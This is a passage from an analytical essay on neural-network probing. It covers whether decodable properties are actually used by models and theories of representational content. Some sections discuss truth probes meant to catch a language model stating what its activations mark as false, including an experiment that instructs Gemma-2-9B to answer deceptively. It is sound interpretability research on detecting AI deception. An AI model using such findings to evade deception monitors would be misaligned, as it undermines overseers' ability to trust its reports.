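*Amnesic Probing* also reports almost no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance for word prediction. But with only six properties, even a rank correlation of 0.85 would not have been statistically significant at the 5% level, so the experiment could not rule out a substantial relationship. The phrase boundaries are better evidence that high accuracy doesn't imply use, because one clear counterexample is enough.

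When BERT does use a property, removing it can show what BERT uses it for. Removing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags lowered BERT's accuracy at predicting hidden words from 82% to 17% for determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. In one case BERT replaced "and" with "rotate". BERT apparently needs part of speech mainly to recognize that a small grammatical word belongs in the gap.

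### Damage to other information

Removing dependency labels took out up to 738 of the 768 dimensions of BERT's activations. That leaves little information of any kind, as the random control confirms. Removing fewer directions reduces this damage, but it can still harm information about properties correlated with the intended one.

Suppose, for example, that an activation has two relevant entries. The first is +1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, and the second is +1 if the subject ends in "s" and −1 if it doesn't. Half the subjects are plural, and the two entries agree in 80% of sentences. Suppose also that the downstream system reads only the second entry, so it doesn't use the subject's number.

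The average activation is (1, 0.6) for plural subjects and (−1, −0.6) for singular ones. Removing the direction (1, 0.6) makes both averages zero, so no linear probe can predict number any more. The activations change as follows:

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Plural, ends in "s" | (1, 1) | (−0.18, 0.29) |
| Plural, other ending | (1, −1) | (0.71, −1.18) |
| Singular, ends in "s" | (−1, 1) | (−0.71, 1.18) |
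| Singular, other ending | (−1, −1) | (0.18, −0.29) |

In four sentences out of five, removing number shrinks the entry that the downstream system reads to less than a third of its original size. If the system adds this entry to other evidence, some of its decisions will change, and it will look as if it had used number. The removal is also incomplete, because the four altered activations all differ from one another, so a nonlinear decoder could still recover number perfectly.

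The random control would not reveal the mistake, because removing a random direction from an activation with hundreds of other entries would hardly change the second entry. *Amnesic Probing* also has a control that gives the network the true labels of the removed property, retrains the output layer and checks whether performance recovers. In the example it would recover, because the ending can be calculated exactly from the number and what is left of the activation. Both controls would therefore support the false conclusion that the downstream system used number.

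Setting only the first entry to zero would leave the ending intact, but a probe could then predict number from the ending with 80% accuracy. Removal therefore cannot be both complete and selective here. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) compares the leading methods on real networks and finds such a trade-off in all of them. In its tests, interventions that changed a property's value were more complete and more reliable than those that removed the property.

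More precise methods can at least avoid unnecessary damage. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the BERT experiments. For each label, mean projection, the method used in the two-entry example, removes the direction between that label's average activation and the average for the rest. All labels then have the same average activation, so any linear probe gives them the same average scores. Because cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores, varying them around that average cannot lower the loss, and a linear probe does no better than one that ignores the activation. LEACE, a related method, provably removes all linear information.

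For dependency labels, the original method removed 779 directions in this rerun, and the newer methods removed 41. Word prediction was 94.1% accurate before any removal. Each cell shows the accuracy after targeted removal, then after the same amount of random removal, in percent:

| Property | Original method | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dependency label | 8.7 / 4.7 | 79.5 / 94.0 | 86.8 / 93.7 |
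| Part of speech, 45 tags | 14.6 / 4.9 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 94.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 73.0 / 90.2 | 86.9 / 94.1 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With the original method, random removal did more harm than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so the rerun gave no evidence that BERT used them. The newer methods do give such evidence, but the effect is much smaller. Removing dependency labels causes a drop of 7 to 15 points instead of 85. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not retest phrase boundaries because the data were not available. Their methods can still produce the error in the two-entry example.

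### Evidence from newer networks

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) uses patching, which replaces an activation with one from another run, to study vision transformers that count objects. In the last layer, probes can read the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but patching these activations no longer affects the answer. In the middle layers, patching changes the answer even though probes recover little about the count, so a low probe score doesn't rule out that the network uses the information.

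The architecture of a decoder-only language model leaves some information unused. The model computes its next word from the last layer's activation at the last position. It doesn't use the last layer's activations at earlier positions for that prediction, however much a probe can read from them.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether the features that align with a successful truth probe also affect a model's answers. They instructed Gemma-2-9B, a 2024 model, to answer deceptively, then asked it whether factual statements were true. They used a sparse autoencoder to split each activation into features, and ranked the features by how well they aligned with the probe's direction and by how strongly the model's answer responded to small changes in them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing 16 features that ranked high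 on both measures changed 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random features. Removing 54 features that ranked high on both changed 27%.

This suggests that a probe's direction can mix features the model uses with others it barely uses. The evidence is modest. The researchers chose the shared features partly for their measured influence on the answer, so these features were likely to show a larger effect. When the researchers ranked features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. Features that ranked high only for the probe still affected the answer much more than random ones did.

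Current models that handle both images and text also retain details that the question doesn't ask about. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to three such models, with 7 to 11 billion parameters, and asked whether a particular object was present. Linear probes on the models' internal activations identified the colours of background objects, and almost every other detail, with near-perfect accuracy.

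The researchers removed nothing in this experiment, so it shows only that these details are irrelevant to the question, not that they have no effect. Some of them do influence the output. When the question was about a blue sphere, the researchers could predict the sphere's size and material from the model's scores for its most likely next words. Such a detail may alter the probabilities of other words without changing the choice between "yes" and "no", so whether it counts as used depends on which output one considers.

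The newer studies therefore confirm that a probe can decode a property the network doesn't use, though they show this for small, openly available models. They also make it less plausible that properties divide sharply into used and unused. A network can use a property slightly, in only one layer, or for one output and not another.

### A probe in the form of an attention head

Measuring V-information requires choosing a family of decoders, and the structure of the network can provide a reason for the choice. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) propose that a probe should have the same form as the component that reads the activation. Under this principle, a linear output layer calls for a linear probe, but most components of a transformer are nonlinear and call for nonlinear probes.

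They apply the principle to attention heads, the components that let one position in a text draw on others. A head has two matrices, K and Q, and scores positions i and j as (Krᵢ)·(Qrⱼ), where rᵢ and rⱼ are their activations. A softmax turns each position's scores into weights that add up to 1. The probe is a head of the same size with new matrices, trained to make each word put its weight on its grammatical head, the word it depends on.

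The probability of a whole parse tree is the product of the weights along its links, divided by the sum of this product over all possible trees. Take the sentence "Dogs bark", with an extra marker for the root of the tree. Suppose "dogs" has a weight of 0.9 for depending on "bark" and 0.1 for depending on the root, while "bark" has a weight of 0.8 for depending on the root and 0.2 for depending on "dogs". The correct tree, in which "bark" depends on the root and "dogs" on "bark", scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The only other tree scores 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The correct tree therefore has a probability of 0.72/0.74 ≈ 0.97 and takes about 0.04 bits to encode.

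Pimentel and colleagues estimate that an English sentence carries 31.2 bits about its tree on average. The attention-head probe extracted up to 28.0 of these from BERT (90%), 27.7 from ALBERT (89%) and 25.5 from RoBERTa (82%). It could not extract most of the tree from an untrained network with the same architecture. Forcing K and Q to be equal, as in some earlier syntax probes, lowered the best result to 23 bits, so those probes had underestimated what a head could extract.

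When the researchers put the weights of BERT's own heads into the same formula, none of the heads produced anything close to a parse tree. Each head is a single member of V that BERT's training selected to improve BERT's predictions, whereas the probe's training searches V for the member that extracts syntax best. The 28 bits are therefore an upper limit on what one such head could extract, and Pimentel and colleagues leave open how close the real heads come to it. Several heads might each use part of the tree.

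The principle is difficult to apply elsewhere for two reasons. First, an attention head produces weights rather than labels, so someone has to decide how to translate its output into the property. Parse trees suit attention weights unusually well because both link pairs of words. Second, the downstream system contains many components, and a probe with the form of all the remaining layers together would be hard to train and powerful enough to compute much of the property itself.

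### Harding's test for use

Harding starts from the same difficulty, that nobody knows how the downstream system decodes a property, but combines probes with an intervention. Her test uses every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for the downstream system. If that system is linear, for example, only linear probes qualify. An intervention a, which changes an activation h into a(h), has to meet two conditions. It must make every plausible probe g for the property less certain:

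H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)).

The intervention must also leave the predictions of plausible probes for all other properties almost unchanged, with a KL divergence from the original predictions close to zero. The system uses the information if it then performs worse at its task.

The second condition prevents false positives. In Harding's example, BERT fills the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us" and correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". Suppose an intervention makes a probe uncertain whether the nouns are singular or plural, and BERT then gives the two verbs equal probability. BERT may have been using that information to choose the verb. But if the intervention also scrambled the information about sentence structure, BERT may instead have become unable to identify which noun was the subject.

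The condition would also detect the error in the two-entry example, which the controls in *Amnesic Probing* miss. A probe that predicts the ending from the second entry might give "s" a probability of 0.99 when that entry is 1. After the removal, the entry is 0.29 and the probability falls to 0.79. The intervention therefore changed another property, so it doesn't qualify as a test of number.

The original removal method falls short of Harding's standard. It targets only linear probes, and nonlinear ones can still recover the property afterwards. It is also stronger than necessary, since it makes linear probes completely uncertain when the test requires only that they become less certain. It also does nothing to protect other properties. Harding still regards it as a rough approximation to her test.

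Nobody can carry out the test exactly, because that would mean checking every plausible probe and every other property. Harding suggests training several probes for each property and treating them as a sample. Researchers can also choose which properties to protect according to the explanations they want to compare, and look for the smallest intervention that works. She leaves open the harder problem of deciding which probes are plausible. If the plausible probes don't include the way the downstream system reads the property, the system may still be able to read it after the intervention, and the property will wrongly seem unused. Correlated properties can also make it impossible to meet both conditions at once.

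Changing an early layer raises a further problem because the change passes through many later computations, and other parts of the network may compensate for the loss. *Amnesic Probing* found something like this when it removed information about the 12 part-of-speech tags from one of BERT's first seven layers. When the word was visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy, so the network had recovered most of the information. An altered activation may also cause errors simply because it is unlike any that the network normally produces. Harding suggests translating each layer's activations into word predictions and checking how these change one layer at a time, so that the downstream system is never more than one layer.

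### Decoding in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have the same dispute about brains. They record activity while a person or animal looks at pictures, train a decoder to identify what the pictures show, and often conclude from its success that the brain area represents those things. In 2019 Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein called this inference the decoder's dictum and argued that it is mistaken, because a decoder can use information that the brain does not use.

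The usual defence of the inference is that a neuron roughly adds up weighted inputs, so the next neurons could also read any information that a linear decoder can. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, give the example of the inferior temporal cortex, a visual area in primates. Researchers say that its neurons represent what kind of object an animal sees, partly because a linear decoder can read this information from them and partly because the information matters to the animal. But like the result for attention heads, this defence shows only what later stages could extract.

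It is easier to settle whether an artificial network uses what a probe finds than whether a brain does. A brain scan gives one value for a small region containing many neurons. In an artificial network, researchers can read and change every entry of an activation, then run the same input again. But they still have to find an intervention that changes only one property.

### Carried, useful, usable and used

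Baker and colleagues distinguish four things people may mean when they say that an internal state represents something. The state may carry information about it, meaning that the two are statistically dependent. The information may be useful for the system's goals. It may be in a format that later stages can use, and those stages may actually use it.

None of the first three guarantees the fourth, and usefulness and format are independent. For a rat looking for food in a maze, details of the walls' texture may be easy to decode but useless. Signals leaving the retina carry useful information about which object is in view, but only a complicated decoder could read it directly.

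The experiments above combine these features in different ways:

| Information | Useful for the task | Usable format | Actually used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense, after training on the past tense only | No | Yes, for a small nonlinear probe | No, in training |
| Phrase boundaries in BERT's last layer, word visible | Apparently not | Yes, for a linear probe | No sign of it |
| Part of speech in BERT's last layer | Yes | Yes, for a linear probe | Probably |
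| Parse trees in BERT's layer 7 | Probably | Mostly, for an attention head | Unknown |
| Unqueried details of an image | Not for this question | Yes, for a linear probe | Partly, in the scores of other words |

Mutual information measures whether an activation carries any information about a property, and V-information measures whether a given family of decoders can extract that information. Neither measures whether the property is useful for the task, which depends on how the property relates to the right answer. In Ravichander and colleagues' artificial task, the presence of a c has no mutual information with the right answer, however well a probe can detect it. Determining whether the network actually uses a property requires an intervention or a detailed understanding of how the network works.

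Baker and colleagues don't treat actual use as the one correct standard for representation. Computer scientists commonly call any layer a representation of its input, which is harmless in a study of, say, how compactly different layers store images. Problems arise when someone demonstrates one of the four features but draws conclusions that depend on another.

### Information that explains performance

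Philosophers who want representations to explain behaviour usually require that the system use them. Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory starts from exploitable correlational information, a correlation reliable enough for a system to use. As Harding describes the theory, such information gives a state its content only if it helps explain how the system performs a task function, a robust form of behaviour that selection or learning has stabilized.

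Part of speech in BERT probably meets this condition. BERT learned to predict missing words, and information about part of speech helps explain how it predicts small grammatical words correctly. The c in the artificial strings doesn't meet the condition because, although the network's state is correlated with the c, an explanation of how the network compares first letters doesn't need to mention it.

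For current models it is less clear which task counts. The colour of a background object doesn't help explain a correct answer about a blue sphere. But training prepares a model for many questions about the same image, and a readily available record of every colour may help explain its success across all of them. Harding points out that language models first learn to predict text, are often trained further with another goal, and can then pick up new tasks from examples in a prompt. She leaves open whether learning from a prompt stabilizes behaviour in the way Shea's theory requires.

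### Idle information is still natural information

Activations that a network doesn't use can still carry information. BERT's last layer, for example, carries information about phrase boundaries whether or not the output layer uses it. Dretske's condition and Scarantino's both concern the probability of a fact given a signal, so neither depends on what happens to the signal afterwards.

Mutual information and V-information depend on how the original activations and labels occur together. A removal experiment replaces those activations and observes the output, so its result cannot raise or lower either quantity. If removing phrase boundaries has no effect, this counts against the claim that BERT's output layer relies on them. On a theory like Shea's, it also counts against the claim that the layer represents them for that purpose. It does not count against the claim that the layer carries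 information about them.

Millikan's earlier account is an exception, because it counts only correlations that influenced how a user came to respond to a sign. For BERT, the relevant evidence would come from the setting in which the word is hidden, since that is how BERT learned to predict words. Removing phrase-boundary information in that setting lowers performance by only 0.8 to 1.5 points, and part of that drop may come from damage to other information.

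## From decodable and used to content

Suppose a linear probe reads grammatical number from a unit in a language model, and switching the unit off makes the model choose the wrong verb form after plural subjects. The unit carries the information in a usable form, and the model uses the unit. It is still unclear whether the unit's activity means that the subject is plural. The activity also predicts properties that the researcher never labelled, so a theory of content has to explain why it means one property rather than another. The theory also has to explain how the activity could be wrong.

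### One unit, two candidate properties

Most English plurals end in "s" and most singular nouns don't. Imagine a unit that responds to four kinds of subject as follows:

| Subject | Number | Ends in "s" | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dogs" | Plural | Yes | Active |
| "dog" | Singular | No | Inactive |
| "children" | Plural | No | Active |
| "bus" | Singular | Yes | Active |

If nouns like "children" and "bus" make up only 20 of 1,000 subjects, a probe for number and a probe for the final letter will both score at least 98%. A researcher will then report that the unit encodes number or that it encodes spelling, depending on which labels they have.

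Harding accepts that in some cases like this, it is indeterminate which property the activations represent. She counts a case as indeterminate when the two properties are so closely correlated that no intervention can change the probes' output for one without changing their output for the other.

### Egan's argument that content is a gloss

The philosopher Frances Egan holds that scientists settle such questions for the convenience of their readers. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, reconstructs her argument to answer it. Egan separates the explanatory core of a theory, which she calls the theory proper, from the gloss scientists put on it. In computational neuroscience, the theory proper consists of the mathematical function a mechanism computes, the algorithm and structures that compute it, and the reliable correlations between internal states and the environment.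 Egan thinks these are enough to explain why a system succeeds at a task and sometimes fails.

Egan argues that content meets neither of two conditions required for it to belong to the theory proper. Scientists would have to sort internal states into kinds partly by their content, and a natural relation, independent of anyone's interests, would have to determine what that content is. An edge detector computes a certain function of the light reaching it, and would compute the same function in surroundings where its activity correlated with something other than edges. A cell that responds to faces also responds to face-like shapes and to two dots above a curved line. On this view, a scientist who writes that the cell represents faces has picked the description that best shows readers why the cell matters.

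The argument fits probing well. Researchers know every weight of an open model, so they can state the function each layer computes, and the labels come from outside the network. Harding replies that we learn very little from this complete low-level account about how the network handles properties such as number. That is a good reason to want a higher-level description, but Egan can agree that glosses are useful and still deny that the facts about the system determine a single one.

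### Face cells

Heemskerk accepts both of Egan's conditions and argues that a 2017 study of macaques by Chang and Tsao meets them. Chang and Tsao described each of 200 pictured faces with a list of 50 numbers. Half of the numbers summarized the positions of landmarks marked on the picture, which captured the face's shape, and the other half described its appearance, such as skin texture and hue. Every face cell has its own list of 50 numbers, and its response to a face depends on the dot product of the two lists (the sum of the products of matching entries). Some cells respond mainly to shape and others mainly to appearance. Since both kinds compute a dot product, Heemskerk concludes that Chang and Tsao distinguished them by content and not by mathematical function.

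One could object that dot products with different lists are different functions. Linear probes for number and for tense also differ only in their weights, and nobody would say they compute the same thing. Heemskerk answers that no mathematical principle determines the numbers in a cell's list, which depend on the aspects of faces the cell responds to. Egan can agree, because her theory proper already includes correlations with the environment. She claims that none of these correlations is privileged.

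Heemskerk's second argument addresses that claim by proposing that a state can represent only what earlier parts of the system can detect and later parts can decode. Suppose a neuron fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue. A researcher who knows the date could use it to detect "grue", an invented property that belongs to green things seen before 2040 and blue things seen afterwards. But if the neurons that receive its signal treat every rate above 50 as 50, the animal cannot read grue from it, so grue is not the neuron's content. This limit depends on the animal, not on the researcher's interests. Chang and Tsao showed that a researcher could reconstruct faces from about 200 cells, but they only inferred that the brain probably reads the cells in the same way, so it is still a hypothesis that the cells meet Heemskerk's condition.

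These limits exclude strange candidates like grue but not closely related ones. The unit in the table responds to both "children" and "bus", so the earlier layers evidently detect plural nouns as well as final letters. Any later layer that can decode grammatical number from the unit can also decode the ending with about the same accuracy.

Heemskerk also concedes more to Egan than his conclusion suggests. He thinks content belongs to the theory proper only when scientists define it in technical terms, as Chang and Tsao did for shape. They never defined "face", so he counts the claim that these cells represent faces as a gloss. Part of speech would do better by this standard, because annotation guidelines define each tag.

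### What training rewarded

In *Representation in Cognitive Science* and in his reply to Egan's review of it, Shea uses a system's history to decide what its states represent. In one of his examples, a rat sets off from a certain spot in a maze while a cell in its brain is firing, and it finds food. The firing correlates with being at that spot, with a black dot on the floor there, and with a particular view of the surroundings. The rat's route led to food because of where it started, and the food reinforced the behaviour. The dot and the view explain the reinforcement only given that they make the location likely, so Shea takes the location to be the content. What caused the behaviour to persist does not depend on what a researcher finds interesting.

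By the same reasoning, the content of the unit in the table is number, if the model uses the unit to choose between "is" and "are". Writers put "are" after "children" and "is" after "bus", and training adjusted the weights to match their choices. The ending helped only because it usually goes with number. On Shea's account, then, the unit means that the subject is plural, and it misrepresents "bus" as plural.

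Not everyone who rejects Egan's view would use this criterion. Frogs snap at small dark things that are usually flies. Shea holds that the frog's internal state represents a fly, or something like a flying nutritious object (he allows some indeterminacy), because eating flies kept the frog's ancestors alive and eating black things as such did not. Heemskerk points out that a toad may be able to decode only the presence of little black dots, even though flies are its food. The two criteria rely on different facts, though both sets of facts hold regardless of anyone's interests. Egan could reply that the choice between the criteria depends on whether one wants to explain how the animal catches its food or why it has the reflex at all.

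### The candidate with the most mutual information

In his doctoral thesis, *How Informational Teleosemantics Works*, Heemskerk (2024) proposes that the content of a representation is the item in the environment with which it shares the most mutual information. He argues that neuroscientists already follow this rule implicitly, for example when they average the stimuli that make a cell fire to find out what the cell represents.

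The unit in the table shows how the rule deals with properties that nearly always coincide. Take 490 sentences about "dogs", 490 about "dog" and 20 exceptions. If 15 of the exceptions are like "children" and 5 are like "bus", the subject is always singular when the unit is inactive, and plural in 505 of 510 cases when it is active. The uncertainty that remains about number is 0.51 × 0.079 ≈ 0.04 bits, out of an initial 1.00. The other values follow in the same way:

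| Mutual information with the unit, in bits | 15 "children", 5 "bus" | 5 "children", 15 "bus" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Number | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Ends in "s" | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Plural or ends in "s" | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Whether the unit's content is number or spelling depends on which exceptions are more common in the text, so its content would change from one corpus to another even though the network had not changed.

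The third row shows a more serious problem with the rule. A unit's mutual information with any property is at most the unit's entropy, and it reaches this limit if the property determines whether the unit is active. "Plural or ends in 's'" determines this by design. So if every property is a candidate, the rule can always select a description of whatever activates the unit, and under that description the unit is never wrong. Mutual information with the identity of the subject noun also reaches the limit, so the rule doesn't give a unique answer.

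Heemskerk restricts the candidates to those that could help explain a capacity of the system, such as recognizing faces. Here the capacity is choosing the right verb. A model that relied on spelling alone would choose correctly after 98% of these subjects, so spelling could explain most of the system's success and presumably remains a candidate. If a stricter notion of function excluded spelling, function would have selected the content, and mutual information would have contributed little.

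Shea also doubts that mutual information, which is a property of a whole set of states, can straightforwardly give the content of a single state. But he considers it a good tool for explaining why a brain processes information in one way and not another.

### Predicting the activation from the properties

An encoding probe reverses the usual direction of prediction to test several candidate properties at once. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, describe each input by a list of properties and train a linear regression to predict the network's activations from that list. They measure the share of the activations' variance that the regression leaves unexplained, then leave out one group of properties and train again. The increase in the unexplained share measures what that group contributes beyond all the others.

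For wav2vec2, a speech model, ordinary probes at their best layers identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, averaged over the possible labels. The two figures have different baselines and don't show which property shapes the activations more. In the encoding probe, leaving out the speech sounds raised the unexplained variance more than leaving out the speaker did. Shen and colleagues also trained a version of the model to identify speakers. In its top layers, speaker identity accounted for almost all the variance the encoding probe could explain, and speech sounds for almost none. An ordinary probe could still identify the speech sounds in those layers with accuracy well above the baseline.

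Their second experiment tested whether syntax still matters once the words are known. In BERT, removing syntactic features from the regression raised the unexplained variance, even with a fastText embedding of each word still included. Shen and colleagues conclude that the model encodes syntax beyond what lexical features explain. However, their syntactic features include the word's position and the sentence's length, which the fastText embeddings hardly predict (an R² of about 0.01). Some of the effect may come from these features rather than from grammar.

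A property's measured contribution also depends on how many numbers describe it. On wav2vec2, reducing the word embeddings from 100 numbers to 25 cut their measured contribution to about 57% of its original value. Shen and colleagues therefore trust comparisons of the same feature across models more than rankings of different features.

Applied to the unit in the table, with ten exceptions of each kind, an encoding probe would give these results:

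| Properties in the regression | Unexplained variance |
|---|---:|
| Number and ending | 2% |
| Number only | 4% |
| Ending only | 4% |
| Neither | 100% |

Together the two properties explain nearly everything, but each adds only two points to what the other explains. The large part they share is credited to neither. If the unit instead followed number exactly, leaving out number would raise the unexplained variance from 0% to 8% and leaving out the ending would change nothing, so the method would identify the right property. It could do so only because of the 20 exceptions. If the two properties always matched, either could replace the other without raising the unexplained variance.

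Encoding probes therefore help with selection when the data contain enough exceptions and the researcher has thought of the right candidates. They are observational, as Shen and colleagues say, so a property that explains much of the variance may still have no effect on the network's output.

### Where a standard of correctness could come from

The problem of error arises for the same reason that the disjunctive property wins. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain the problem with an argument from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state occurs when an animal sees a dog, and sometimes when it sees a horse in poor light. The correlations fit the content "dog, or horse in poor light" at least as well as they fit "dog". If the state means "dog", its occurrence when the animal sees the horse is an error, but if it has the disjunctive content,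 there is no error.

A limited decoder partly explains how an activation can misrepresent something. Suppose the singular subject "bus" activates the unit, and a probe assigns "plural" a probability of 0.9. The probe has given the activation a definite reading, and the reading is wrong. But the error depends on the researcher's choice of labels, since a probe trained on word endings could read the same activation correctly.

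A task sets a standard of success that does not depend on the probe's labels. If the task is to continue a sentence as its writer did, "the bus are" is a failure. Shea uses this point against Egan, arguing that reliable correlations may explain how a system keeps producing a certain outcome but not why that outcome counts as a success.

Harding stipulates the task, which is convenient for experiments but makes the attributed content depend on the researcher's interests again. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, derives the task from training instead. He imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and that few people have heard. A model that still answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict the most likely next word. Pre-training on text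 rewards predicting likely words, whether or not the resulting statements are true. Further training on human ratings can reward true answers, so Williams thinks models trained this way can acquire truth-tracking tasks.

Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, reach a similar view. They require that a state must carry information about something in the world, perhaps through a long chain of human observers and writers, and that selection must have favoured the state because it carries that information. They think fine-tuning for accuracy is the clearest way for a language model to meet the second requirement. More tentatively, they suggest that prediction alone may be enough in narrow domains such as board games, where tracking the board helps a model predict legal moves.

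Human ratings, however, bring back the problem of selection. Raters reward answers that seem true to them. By Shea's test, the rater's approval directly caused the reward, and truth contributed only to the extent that it made approval likely. The argument is stronger when training checks answers against the facts.

Landau and Keren discuss Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact copy of a person that a lightning strike creates by accident. On classical historical theories, Swampman's states have no content because nothing selected them, which many people find odd. The equivalent for networks would be random weights that happened to match a trained model's. Every probe and intervention would give the same results on both, yet only the trained model's states would have content. Shea accepts that Swampman has no settled content at first, but thinks it can acquire some by learning from feedback.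 Heemskerk prefers a notion of function that does not depend on history and argues that it still allows for misrepresentation. If Shea is right, experiments on a finished network cannot establish content without some knowledge of how it was trained.

### Harding's correction test

Harding combines a decoder with a task to test for particular errors. In her example, a version of BERT trained to judge grammar wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room." A researcher suspects that BERT has taken "waltzes" for a verb. To find out, she changes the activation h into a(h) so that probes for part of speech read it more correctly, and checks whether BERT's judgement improves. Every plausible probe g has to satisfy

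KL(p ‖ g(a(h))) < KL(p ‖ g(h)),

where p is the true distribution over the labels. Since "waltzes" is certainly a noun here, each side is simply −log₂ of the probability that the probe gives to "noun". Raising that probability from 0.2 to 0.6 lowers the divergence from 2.32 to 0.74 bits. Probes for other properties should hardly change, as in Harding's test for use. If BERT then gives "grammatical" a higher probability, the activation misrepresented the word's part of speech.

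One way to find such a change is to move the activation in small steps that reduce a probe's loss. Another is to insert the activation from a similar sentence in which the word is a noun. Harding points out that the second method assumes BERT represented the other sentence correctly, which is the kind of thing the test is supposed to establish.

Taken literally, the definition is too broad. If the probes already give the true label a probability of 0.9, raising it to 0.99 may improve the output slightly, and the activation then counts as misrepresenting a property that it represented fairly well. The same problem arises with the earlier unit that is active for 90 plural and 90 singular subjects in 1,000 sentences. When the unit is active, a calibrated probe gives each label a probability of 0.5. If the model uses the unit, raising the probability of the true label should help in all 180 sentences,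 so the unit would count as misrepresenting the plural subjects as well as the singular ones. Harding treats representation as a matter of degree and might accept this. A researcher looking for outright mistakes could also require that the probes favour a false label before the change.

The test's main advantage is that it can use the exceptions to separate correlated properties. For the sentences about "bus", correcting the number that a probe reads from the unit means switching the unit off, which should help the model choose "is". For the sentences about "children", correcting the ending that a probe reads from the unit also means switching it off, but this should make the model write "children is". Correction therefore improves the output only if the unit stands for number. Neither change strictly meets Harding's conditions, because probes for number and for spelling read the same unit,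 so both readings change. Still, the opposite effects on the verb are evidence about which property the task requires, and neither mutual information nor an encoding probe can provide that evidence.

### Correspondences between structures

So far the question has been what a single state means. On structural accounts, a set of states represents a set of things because relations among the states mirror relations among the things, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Williams applies this view to language models. For example, a model's activations for colour words are arranged in a way that partly matches the similarities between the colours.

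Such matches are easy to find. Williams remarks that distances in a frog's brain activity might happen to match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but nobody would think that the frog represents asteroids. Landau and Keren make a related criticism of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that large models come to resemble one another because they all approximate the same underlying reality. The evidence for it comes from measuring how similarly two models arrange the same inputs, but this similarity does not determine what either arrangement is about. Landau and Keren also cite a 2026 study in which many of these resemblances disappeared after the researchers corrected for chance matches in large models.

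Williams therefore requires that the system exploit the correspondence. Later processing must respond to the relations among the states, and the system's success must depend on how closely these relations match the ones in the world. He cites an experiment by Merullo and colleagues as suggestive evidence that later processing responds to such relations. They extracted the vector that a model added when it went from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector in other contexts turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", though it had no effect in 37% of cases.

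For the second requirement, he describes a 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues that is close to a correction test. They trained probes to predict a city's coordinates from the activations of two language models, then pushed the activations towards or away from the values that the probes associated with the true coordinates. Pushing them away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while pushing them towards those values helped only slightly, perhaps because the models had little room to improve.

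Williams has two reservations about this result. First, the models had only learned to predict text, so by his own criterion their success should be measured by how likely an answer is, not by whether it is true. Second, Chen and colleagues tested only one correspondence. The way people write about places mirrors geography to some extent, so the models may have relied on a map of word use. Williams suggests comparing cases where geography and word use differ. Texts probably mention Australia more often with Sydney than with Canberra, and Nigeria more often with Lagos than with Abuja. As with "children" and "bus", such exceptions would help decide between the two explanations. If tightening the match with real capitals improves a model's performance more than tightening the match with word use does, the model exploits the real structure.

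### Probes for truth

Truth probes raise all of these problems. Researchers train them to predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true, partly hoping to catch the model saying something that its activations mark as false.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested two methods. One trains a probe on labelled true and false statements. The other uses no labels and trains a probe to give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one and are not both close to a half. Both methods failed to generalize in very basic ways. For instance, probes trained on statements without negation did poorly on negated ones.

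A small example shows how this can happen even if a model does track truth. Suppose an activation has one entry t, which is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. A second entry is s or −s, depending on whether the main words belong together, as "Paris" and "France" do. In plain statements the two entries always agree in sign. If training favours small weights, the probe's weights will be proportional to 1 and s. "Paris is not in France" is false although its words belong together, and in negated statements generally the signs are opposite. The probe's score is then proportional to

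t × (1 − s²).

If s is 1, the score is always zero and the probe does no better than chance. If s is 2, the probe misclassifies every negated statement, although it classified all the plain ones correctly. Including negated statements in the training data would solve this problem, but other correlates of truth would remain, such as being widely believed. The method without labels doesn't rule them out either. Often either a statement or its negation is widely believed, but not both, so a probe for popular belief could satisfy that method's rule almost as well as a probe for truth.

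Later results are better. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained on simple statements can generalize to logically transformed statements and to question answering. It also finds that not all models have a consistent truth direction, and that more capable models represent truth more consistently, especially under negation. Word association is therefore a less plausible explanation of the probe results for those models. Tiwari and colleagues' removal experiments add modest evidence that a model uses some features aligned with a truth probe.

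Even if a probe generalized perfectly and found a direction that the model used, it would remain unclear what the direction represents. In a model trained only on text, the direction might have survived training because it tracked what people are likely to write. Williams allows that such a model could still represent the facts as an intermediate step. For example, to imitate someone who is bad at geography, it might start with the real capital and then change it. Fine-tuning for accuracy gives a stronger reason to expect states that represent truth, though the doubt about raters still applies.

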